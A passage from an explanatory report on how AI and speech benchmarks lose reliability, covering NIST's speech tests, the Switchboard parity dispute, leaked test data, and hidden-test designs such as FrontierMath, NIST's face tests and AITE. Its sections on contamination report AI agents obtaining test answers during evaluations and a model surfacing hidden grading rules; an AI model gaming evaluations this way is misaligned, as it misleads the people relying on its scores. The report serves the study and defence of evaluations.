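| Meetings, recorded by microphones on the table | 2007 | 40.6% |

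The results in the table appear to get worse over 20 years because the programme switched to harder speech as error rates fell. Two years after the newspaper dry run, a Cambridge system had a 7 per cent error rate on dictation with an unrestricted vocabulary and beat 14 competitors, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*. By 1998 the main test was broadcast news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate on that test fell from 16.2 to 13.5 per cent in a year.

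*History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* reproduces a 1999 version of NIST's well-known chart of this history, which plots error rates from 1 to 100 per cent against year. The chart labels read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech separately, so it is a set of short curves that each show progress on one task over a few years. Joining them into a single trend would need a link between each old test and its successor, for example from running the same systems on both.

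Cost was one reason to move to a new task before the old one was fully solved. Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo explain in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation* that NIST and the researchers turned to meetings in 2002 because error rates on broadcast news had fallen to about six times the human rate, and further progress would soon have become expensive to measure. As a system approaches human accuracy, more of its apparent errors come from passages where the transcript itself is doubtful. Whoever runs the test then needs either a much larger test or extremely careful transcribers.

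Systems had plenty of room for improvement on meetings, where people interrupt one another, walk about and sit far from the microphone. The 40.6 per cent in the table is for conference meetings, including passages with up to four people talking at once. The best system got 49.8 per cent on lectures.

The meeting tests had no clear end. A NIST web page still described the Rich Transcription series as continuing in 2012, but the agency's list of rounds stops at 2009. The last listed round with telephone speech was in October 2004.

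### Making rounds comparable

Even within one task, a new round could be easier or harder than the last. Pallett admitted this flaw in the first tests. NIST had usually taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape, and people tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually later. The June 1988 sentences came from blocks that earlier rounds had not used, so they may have been recorded later in the session. If so, the speakers' fatigue or boredom caused part of any difference between the rounds. Pallett recommended choosing future test sentences at random from the whole session.

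NIST had also tried reusing difficult material. In one part of the October 1987 test, four speakers each read 25 sentences, including ten that BBN's system had got wrong in March. The reuse was meant to show progress, but nobody completed the analysis. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a system that fails on a sentence partly by bad luck will often do better on it the next time without having improved.

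The October 1989 round had a better design. *October 1989 Benchmark Tests* (1989) describes 600 new recordings, half for each kind of system, plus a "Test/Retest Set" of 300 recordings from February. NIST encouraged teams to run both sets. Teams could compare their results on the old recordings directly with February's, and use the new ones to check whether any improvement carried over to unfamiliar material. But they had had the old recordings for eight months and could have tuned their systems on them.

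A progress set, which is a hidden test set that the steward reuses from round to round, reduces this weakness. NIST has used progress sets in its series on recognising languages and speakers. Each round also has a new test, which may differ a great deal from the last. In 2016, for example, the speaker series introduced telephone calls in Cantonese, Cebuano, Mandarin and Tagalog. Because the progress set stays the same, a lower error rate on it is fairly good evidence of a better system, provided that the answers stay secret. But every score gives developers a little information about the hidden set, so it slowly becomes less reliable as a measure of progress.

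Broadcast news posed a particular difficulty because its content changes over time. Even a good speech recogniser will probably get a new minister's name wrong if the name wasn't in its training data. For the 1998 test, NIST chose recordings from two time periods. Comparing a system's scores on the two parts can show how far its accuracy depends on when the news was broadcast.

In 2007 the organisers of the meeting tests created a separate test for a new kind of recording, coffee breaks at lectures. Mixing these recordings into the lecture test would have broken the comparison with earlier years. The organisers selected the lecture excerpts by the same method as before, but the 2007 lectures had fewer people and more discussion than those of 2006, so using the same method did not guarantee the same difficulty.

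### The telephone test of 2000

The telephone test of March 2000 outlasted the series it belonged to. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts* (2002) covers the test's 40 English conversations. Half of the calls came from Switchboard, a collection in which strangers discuss a set topic, and half from CallHome, in which people talk to friends and relatives. Five research sites took part. The best single system had an error rate of 25.4 per cent, which NIST (2000) broke down into 15.2 per cent substitutions, 7.7 per cent deletions and 2.5 per cent insertions.

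NIST's tests normally became development material after the round ended. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* describes how Switchboard calls that organisers had held back for testing became available for publication after several rounds. But researchers kept testing on the 2000 set after it was published, and no steward controlled how often they ran it or which results they reported. *Deep Speech* (2014) observed that researchers often reported results only for its easier Switchboard half.

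In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached "human parity" on this test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that the recogniser made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers. IBM checked the claim and disagreed. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), IBM's recogniser made fewer errors than Microsoft's, but the transcribers IBM tested also made fewer errors than those Microsoft had used.

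| Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft and IBM measured human transcription differently. Microsoft included the recordings in the weekly workload of its usual transcription company without mentioning a test. One person transcribed and a second corrected, and both heard short, separate clips, as the recogniser did. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment. Three selected people each transcribed the recordings, listening several times, and a fourth checked their work. IBM then reported the best transcriber's score. Its transcribers could also hear whole conversations, which may explain why they did much better than Microsoft's on CallHome.

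In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft that human accuracy is a "moving target", since more transcribers or more discussion among them would lower the error rate again. They acknowledged that the differences between Microsoft's recogniser and its transcribers were not statistically significant. In August 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber.

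IBM also objected to the test itself. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half, 36 also appeared in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues argued that this overlap made recognisers look better than they were. Researchers had caught the same mistake in time in 1988, and Stolcke and Droppo supposed that this one was an oversight.

Stolcke and Droppo tested this argument. Their recogniser made more errors on the four unfamiliar speakers (7.5 per cent) than on the familiar ones (5.9 per cent). But human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed almost the same gap (7.7 against 6.0 per cent), so the four speakers were evidently harder to understand. This removes the most obvious evidence of an unfair advantage, although four people are too few to rule out a small one.

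Results were less impressive on tests that researchers had used less often. Saon and colleagues ran IBM's recogniser on four sets from 2002 to 2004 that had been unused for more than a decade, partly to allay fears that they had fitted it to the 2000 test. Its error rate was between 7.1 and 8.3 per cent on these, and averaged about 8 per cent over all six sets. On the 2003 test, very careful transcribers had disagreed with one another on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the words, roughly half the recogniser's error rate, and quick transcribers on 9.6 per cent. This suggests that by 2017 machines had caught up with people doing routine transcription, but probably not with people taking great care.

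Error rates on the 2000 test continued to fall. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, reached 4.3 per cent on its Switchboard half and thought they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark. Because they had chosen some of their system's settings by trying out values on the 2000 test, they also checked the system on other tests. Its error rate was 4.6 per cent on the Switchboard part of the 2001 test, which suggests that the tuning had done little to make the 2000 result misleading. On the Switchboard part of the 2003 test it was 7.2 per cent. Whether the cause was familiar voices, tuning or harder calls, the gap shows that a good result on one test is weak evidence of how well a system recognises telephone speech in general.

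By 2021, nearly half of the errors recorded for IBM's system on the Switchboard test came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a professional linguist to check the transcripts against the recordings. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because a script supplied with the test had expanded every "I'm" in the reference to "I am", whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and more lenient rules for hesitations and sounds such as "uh-huh", the system's error rate fell from 4.3 to 2.3 per cent.

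Faria and colleagues also sent the recordings to commercial human transcription services. The two whose transcripts identified the speakers scored 4.3 and 4.8 per cent under the new rules, clearly behind IBM's system. However, IBM's system was given the start and end of each utterance, and it also benefited from the familiar voices and the tuning. The commercial recognisers got whole recordings without this help. The best of them scored 4.5 per cent, about the same as the human services, and cost a few cents a minute instead of more than a dollar.

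No correction can make the transcripts perfect, because conversational speech has no objective record apart from what people hear. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) makes this point about the parity claim, in which human transcripts were the standard for judging both the machine and other humans. A few doubtful words hardly mattered when error rates were around 25 per cent, but at 5 per cent they could decide whether the machine or the human scored better.

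The 2000 test has no single official successor. Some researchers have gone back to using it for tuning. *Improving the Training Recipe for a Robust Conformer-based Hybrid Model* (2022) does this and reports results on the 2001 test, which is almost as old. Others doubt that any one test could replace it. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021), a Google paper, notes that even systems with impressive benchmark scores struggle when people use them for something else.

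## How do test questions leak, and how does repeated use wear a test out?

Researchers who tuned speech recognisers on the telephone test of 2000 knew they were doing it, but developers of large language models may train on test questions without knowing. Their training text is copied from much of the web and often includes test questions with their answers. Some models can also search the web while they take a test. Even when the questions stay secret, developers learn something from every score they receive, and they can try many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

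### Test text in the training data

People copy a new test into code repositories, forum threads and later datasets, and developers then collect the copies as training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that this copying shortens the time a new test stays clean. Leaks can also be deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) says one common cause is that developers add test questions to the training data to raise their scores.

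*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe case in a study of four Chinese base models, which are models trained on raw text but not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, it also reproduced the test's misspelling "examble".

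The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, without being shown any of it in the prompt. ERNIE did this for 96 per cent of the questions in HumanEval, 85 per cent of those in OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80 per cent of those in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. DeepSeek's model did it for 9 per cent, zero and under 1 per cent respectively. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong.

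| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last after the recalculation. This is harsh, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Neither the recalculated 68.6 nor the original 85.2 is an estimate of its real ability.

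Grading rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden grading program checks them. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges. This could have been a good guess, since vocal ranges are standard textbook material. But during normal work, the model's output contained apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor, and that is harder to explain as guessing.

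### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can look up answers during a test, even if it hasn't memorised them. *Search time Contamination* named this problem and found that models did significantly better on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, when they retrieved an unprotected copy with the answers.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what an agent called Tongyi Deep Research read while taking six medical tests. On MedMCQA, one of the older tests, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 98 per cent of these right, compared with 84 per cent of those for which its searches turned up only web addresses associated with tests. Gaining 13 or 14 points on a quarter of the questions adds about three points to the total, which fits the researchers' finding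 that contamination raised scores by up to 4 per cent. The comparison assumes that questions with answers online are about as hard as the others. A commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another of the tests.

Government testers have the same problem. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the logs of its agent tests and found several cases in which agents had obtained solutions. Human reviewers confirmed these cases.

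### Tuning to the test

Developers also use test scores to decide which changes to a model to keep. Outsiders rarely see how often they do this, so the evidence is mostly indirect. One method is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether a model's score falls. MaxxBench does this for 89 programming tasks from an existing test, altering the requirements or the starting code and updating the solutions to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Choosing changes by test score would explain these drops, but so would leaked solutions or altered tasks that are harder than the originals.

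In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of tuning in a controlled experiment. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, and companies whose models take part can collect the visitors' questions. The researchers trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. On a test that closely resembles the Arena, the model won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9 per cent with 70 per cent Arena data, but it improved little on other tasks.

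### Publishing only the best of many variants

The Arena also allowed some companies to test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google between January and March that year. They found none from academic laboratories.

To see what a company could gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each copy, so a company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck. Two versions that did differ, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059.

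Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to the Arena's organisers about how seldom its own model appeared. The experiment with identical copies is still convincing because its result doesn't depend on assumptions about anyone's motives. The simulation is less convincing because the paper's estimates of the gain are inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

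### How much luck is worth

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a system guesses every answer. Its true accuracy is 50 per cent, but its score varies by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. If 100 systems guess independently, the best of them will on average score about 4 points above 50, or 2.5 standard errors. The best of 10,000 will on average score about 6 points above. The gain from luck therefore grows slowly with the number of attempts, and a test with four times as many questions would halve it.

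Real submissions are rarely independent. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are correlated, and picking the best one inflates the score only through the luck they don't share. If the correlation is 0.75, the unshared part has a quarter of the variance and half the standard error, so the inflation is half as large as it would be for independent submissions.

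| Guessers | Average best score if independent | Average best score if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 53.0% |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that 66 image classifiers tended to get the same images wrong. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent.

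*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a language model's lead must be to be convincing when its developer may have secretly tried other versions. Under the paper's assumptions, 27 variants with correlated scores require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strong the correlation is. Outsiders can't measure this correlation because they never see the rejected variants. It also depends on how the leaderboard combines its tests. For one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled but 0.46 for the average score used in the ranking, because most of the chance variation in that average came from a small mathematics test.

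Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of adjacent entries on a popular public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tried only one model. Chance error alone makes most of the fine ranking on such a leaderboard meaningless.

### Learning from the scores

The guessers in the table ignored their scores. A participant who uses them can do far more damage, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed with a simple attack. The participant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among the kept lists. These lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

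On the test with 1,000 questions, a vote based on 100 random lists would score about 57 per cent, and one based on 10,000 would score about 96 per cent. The participant would still get 50 per cent on new questions, having learned nothing about the subject. With k submissions and n questions, this attack can inflate the best score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount proportional to √(k/n). If participants chose all their submissions in advance, the inflation would grow only as √(log k / n).

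Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from each submission:

1. The organiser records the best score that the participant has been shown so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the record by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the old record again.

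With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times they submit. Blum and Hardt defined a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any time, between the best score shown and the true score of the best submission so far. They proved that, for k submissions and n test questions, a suitable margin very likely keeps this error within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than some constant multiple of √(log k / n). On 1,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 12 per cent.

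A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. A submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a prediction competition website, and the ranking hardly changed. Under their attack, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance.

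The simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so a team can get around it by opening several accounts. By the calculation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also keeps honest developers from learning about real improvements smaller than the margin.

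Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout for a slightly different situation. An analyst has free access to training data and wants to check many ideas against a hidden set of the same kind. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the hidden data.
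2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the algorithm returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the hidden result with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the analyst makes m queries with a budget of B. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times, provided that the number of hidden examples is at least of the order of

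(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

Because m appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can make an enormous number of queries, as long as few of them overfit.

The researchers demonstrated the danger on random data, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the correct label. The analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most closely related to the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its true accuracy was 50 per cent, but it scored more than 63 per cent on the reused hidden set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was about right.

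Both methods require a steward who controls the answers and does all the scoring, so neither helps once a test is public. Thresholdout also needs training data of the same kind as the test data, which many tests of general-purpose models don't have.

### Two reassuring studies from 2019

Researchers in image recognition had none of these protections. By 2019 they had been tuning classifiers on the same two tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both tests for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the label checkers the original instructions.

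Every classifier did worse on the new images. On ImageNet the drops were 11 to 14 points, and the best classifier fell from 83 to 72 per cent. But the ranking barely changed, and newer classifiers lost slightly less than older ones. An extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning had caused the drops, newer classifiers should have lost the most, because their developers could learn from years of earlier scores. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

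Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked at 120 Kaggle contests. Kaggle scores each submission on two parts of the test. Contestants see their score on one part throughout, while the other stays secret until the end and decides the winner. Contestants who had fitted their systems to the visible part should have scored lower on the secret one. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this, and even among the best submissions the effect was typically less than one percentage point. In most of the exceptions, the test set was very small or the organiser had not split it at random.

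Similarity between submissions is part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt suggest that another part is that developers who check a score only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of tests makes results more reliable. Their evidence supports that doubt for contests with a large test set, honest participants and secret answers.

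### Does this hold for models trained on the web?

Both studies looked for overfitting that comes from tuning models to test scores. Kaggle's contestants did not have the answers, and the image classifiers were trained mainly on a fixed dataset separate from the test. Training data taken from the web may include the test itself, and if it does, the 2019 findings no longer apply.

The most reassuring result in the ImageNet study was the stable ranking, but ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that leaks can change a ranking. Rankings can stay the same if all developers have benefited from leaks to a similar degree. In the MaxxBench comparison, Kimi and DeepSeek both lost 13 to 16 points, and Kimi stayed ahead. But ERNIE and DeepSeek's base model had been exposed to very different amounts of the tests, and a buyer looking only at their scores could not have known.

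None of this recent work overturns the finding that ordinary repeated scoring does little harm. But it means that a steward who worries mainly about how often developers see their scores may be guarding against the smaller danger.

### Detecting contamination

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

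The most direct way to detect leaked questions is to search for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. Such a search for Meta's Llama 2 found significant contamination in more than 16 per cent of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Most outsiders can't run this kind of search because developers seldom publish their training data. It also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

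Outsiders can instead check whether a model recites the test, as the study of base models did. A long, exact recitation is close to proof that the model was trained on the test, but a model may have been trained on it and still not recite it. ERNIE recited 96 per cent of HumanEval but only 6 per cent of HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more thorough checks and rewritten solutions. The second figure is probably lower because the matching rule required the exact reference solution. Older methods check whether a question is unusually predictable to a model, or whether the model can complete it from its first half. Their results are more ambiguous because conventional wording can make a question easy to predict or complete even if the model never saw it.

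Test designers can also prepare for leaks by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a trained model can reproduce the string, its training data probably contained it, though the source may have been a web page about the marker rather than the test. The marker doesn't help when people copy the questions without it, as they often do. And because filtering is voluntary, a marker can't stop a developer who wants to train on the questions.

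A second test with new questions of the same kind can reveal a leak even when the training data is secret. If a model does much worse on the new test, it may have seen the original. But the new test may also be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet was despite great care. Comparing several models helps, because extra difficulty should lower all their scores, while a leak should cause a drop mainly in models that saw the original. Once published, the new test can leak too, so it stays reliable only while the steward keeps it hidden.

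Testers can check for leaks without writing a twin by comparing a model's scores on existing questions that first appeared before and after the end of its training data. A sudden drop suggests that the model had seen the older questions. But newer questions may be harder or cover less familiar subjects, and some are old questions in new wording. Developers may also train the model on later data without announcing it. If the model can search the web during the test, it may find published answers even to questions newer than its training data.

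To catch answers found by search, testers have to check the logs. Reading every log by hand takes too long, and NIST warns that spot checks may miss cheating because it is rare. Matching web addresses against known hosts of test data is quick, but it misses forums and revision sites, and a match doesn't show that the page contained the answer. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the retrieved text. On one test where people had checked the results, it raised no false alarms but missed about a sixth of the leaked answers. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a similar tool at CAISI.

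## Which ways of hiding a test work, and what do they cost?

Since nobody can reliably detect contamination afterwards, stewards try to prevent it by hiding some of the test. They can write new questions for every round, publish the questions but withhold the answers, keep part of the test private, or sequester the data. Sequestered data never leaves the steward, so the developer has to bring the system to the steward.

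| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who runs the system | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions each round | Participants just before the deadline, everyone later | The steward until scoring, everyone later | Participants | Nearly everything, once the round is over |
| Public questions, hidden answers | Everyone | The steward | Participants | The questions, but not the answer key |
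| Partly private set | Everyone for the public part, the steward for the rest | The same | Anyone on the public part, usually the steward on the rest | The public part, and whether scores on the two parts agree |
| Sequestered data | The steward and whoever supplied the data | The same | The steward | The published method and results |

TREC uses new topics each year, which gives outsiders the most to check, but somebody has to write and judge them every time. Hiding only the answers takes less work, but a developer can pay people to answer the published questions and then train on their answers. This takes a few days of clerical work for photographs of dogs and cars but could take experts months for research-level mathematics, so hiding the answers protects hard tests better. That advantage shrinks as AI models improve, because a developer can also have its strongest model answer the questions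 and train other models on those answers.

### FrontierMath and its owner

How well a partly private test set works depends on the agreement about who may see it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI employees publicly described it as a "strongly held out" test. OpenAI then reported a record score on it for its new model, o3.

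Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as its sponsor, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

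In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online discussion from January 2025, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, but it could still have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the holdout set.

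Epoch set the holdout at 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions, which made the holdout a weaker safeguard than the "unseen" set Besiroglu had described. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It remained free to test any company's model and publish the result, but still needed OpenAI's written permission to show the commissioned problems to anyone else.

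If a model can really solve a quarter of problems like these, its score on a 50-problem holdout has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The holdout could therefore reveal a badly inflated score, but not a modest advantage from having seen the rest. A larger holdout would be more sensitive, but the sponsor would have paid for more problems that it can't fully use.

### Face recognition: software goes to the images

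NIST's face recognition tests avoid this difficulty because no developer receives the test images. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* opened the tests to organisations worldwide, free of charge. The tests run continuously, so developers can submit software when it is ready instead of waiting for an annual round.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out NIST's rules for testing face recognition software. NIST provides no training images and treats the software as a black box, so developers don't have to reveal how it works. The software may not learn from the images it processes or contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Before the test, NIST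 runs the software on separate validation images and checks that the output is identical to the developer's. This catches installation faults without using up any test images.

NIST lets each developer submit only once every four months, partly to slow tuning to the test data. That allows about 30 submissions in ten years. But each submission reveals more than a single score, because NIST breaks down the errors by population group and type of image.

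Some of the images, such as pictures of child exploitation, could never go into a public test because they are illegal to possess in most countries. NIST tests on them because software that identifies victims has to work on such pictures. The hidden collections are also very large. For a 2019 study of how accuracy differs between demographic groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people.

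Developers have a strong commercial reason to accept these terms. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that many public and private contracts expect a NIST evaluation, and some explicitly require one. But everybody then depends on one laboratory's computers. Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)* reports that NIST has paused its face and iris tests at least once to upgrade its systems. During a pause, developers can't get an equivalent score anywhere else.

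### TIRA: the same idea in search research

TIRA, a platform from the research group Webis, lets organisers of shared evaluations collect software instead of the output that TREC collects. It keeps each submission in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), so the organisers can run the software again after the contest. A TREC run from 1999 is a fixed list of documents for 50 topics, so getting that system's results on another topic would require rebuilding the system.

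TIREx, a later extension, connects TIRA to standard search collections. One reason for it, according to Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2024) in *TIREx*, is that nobody can ensure that language models were not trained on the test data. Participants package their search systems, and the platform runs them in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which they can't pass on the test data. This is practical on a fairly large scale. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform (Extended Abstract)* describes running 50 standard search methods on 32 tasks, 1,600 runs in all, in less than a week on a medium-sized cluster.

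A sandbox can't undo an earlier leak, so it gives little protection to collections that are already public. It also can't run search systems that need to send each query to a commercial language model over the internet, as many recent ones do.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In late July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the sequestered approach to general AI models. NIST (2026) wants AITE to be a neutral third party that uses publicly unreleased data to measure the state of the art in many fields. Volunteer data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, along with a meaningful task, and in return NIST measures how well leading models do that task. Volunteer model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

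This could solve most stewards' problem of finding fresh material. A hospital or laboratory may own data that would make an excellent test but have no staff to run one, and it may be unwilling or unable to publish the data. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive but not secret material.

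The first three tasks combine images with text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of the only model listed in mid-August 2026. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Task | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Look at part of a measurement chart and give the probability that it shows one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30), mean squared error |
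| Human genome variants | Look at an image of a small region of the genome and decide whether a list of variants there is correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572), average error rate |
| Public safety events | Look at three frames from a video and decide whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104), weighted cost of errors |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and researchers adjust them largely by trial and error. Mean squared error measures how far the model's three probabilities are from an expert's. The error rate in the genome task averages two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct lists and accepting incorrect ones. The public safety score gives missed emergencies and false alarms different weights.

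The intervals help readers avoid making too much of small differences. The upper end of the public safety interval is more than three times its lower end. In the genome result, the model did worse than random guessing, which would have an average error rate of 0.5, and by more than bad luck can explain. Reversing every answer would have lowered its error rate to about 0.44.

NIST calls the model "Example Model 1" and reveals only that it is open source and dates from autumn 2025. According to the programme's road map, the leaderboard will identify models by name, so this entry is probably there to demonstrate the system. There is no sign of further results since August.

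NIST plans four phases. In the first, it will accept a very limited number of extra tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it will accept a small number chosen to widen the range of tasks, and in the third, a large number. In the fourth, it aims for long-term growth in line with new needs, and it eventually hopes to have hundreds of tasks and fully automatic testing. NIST gives no dates for the phases because their timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

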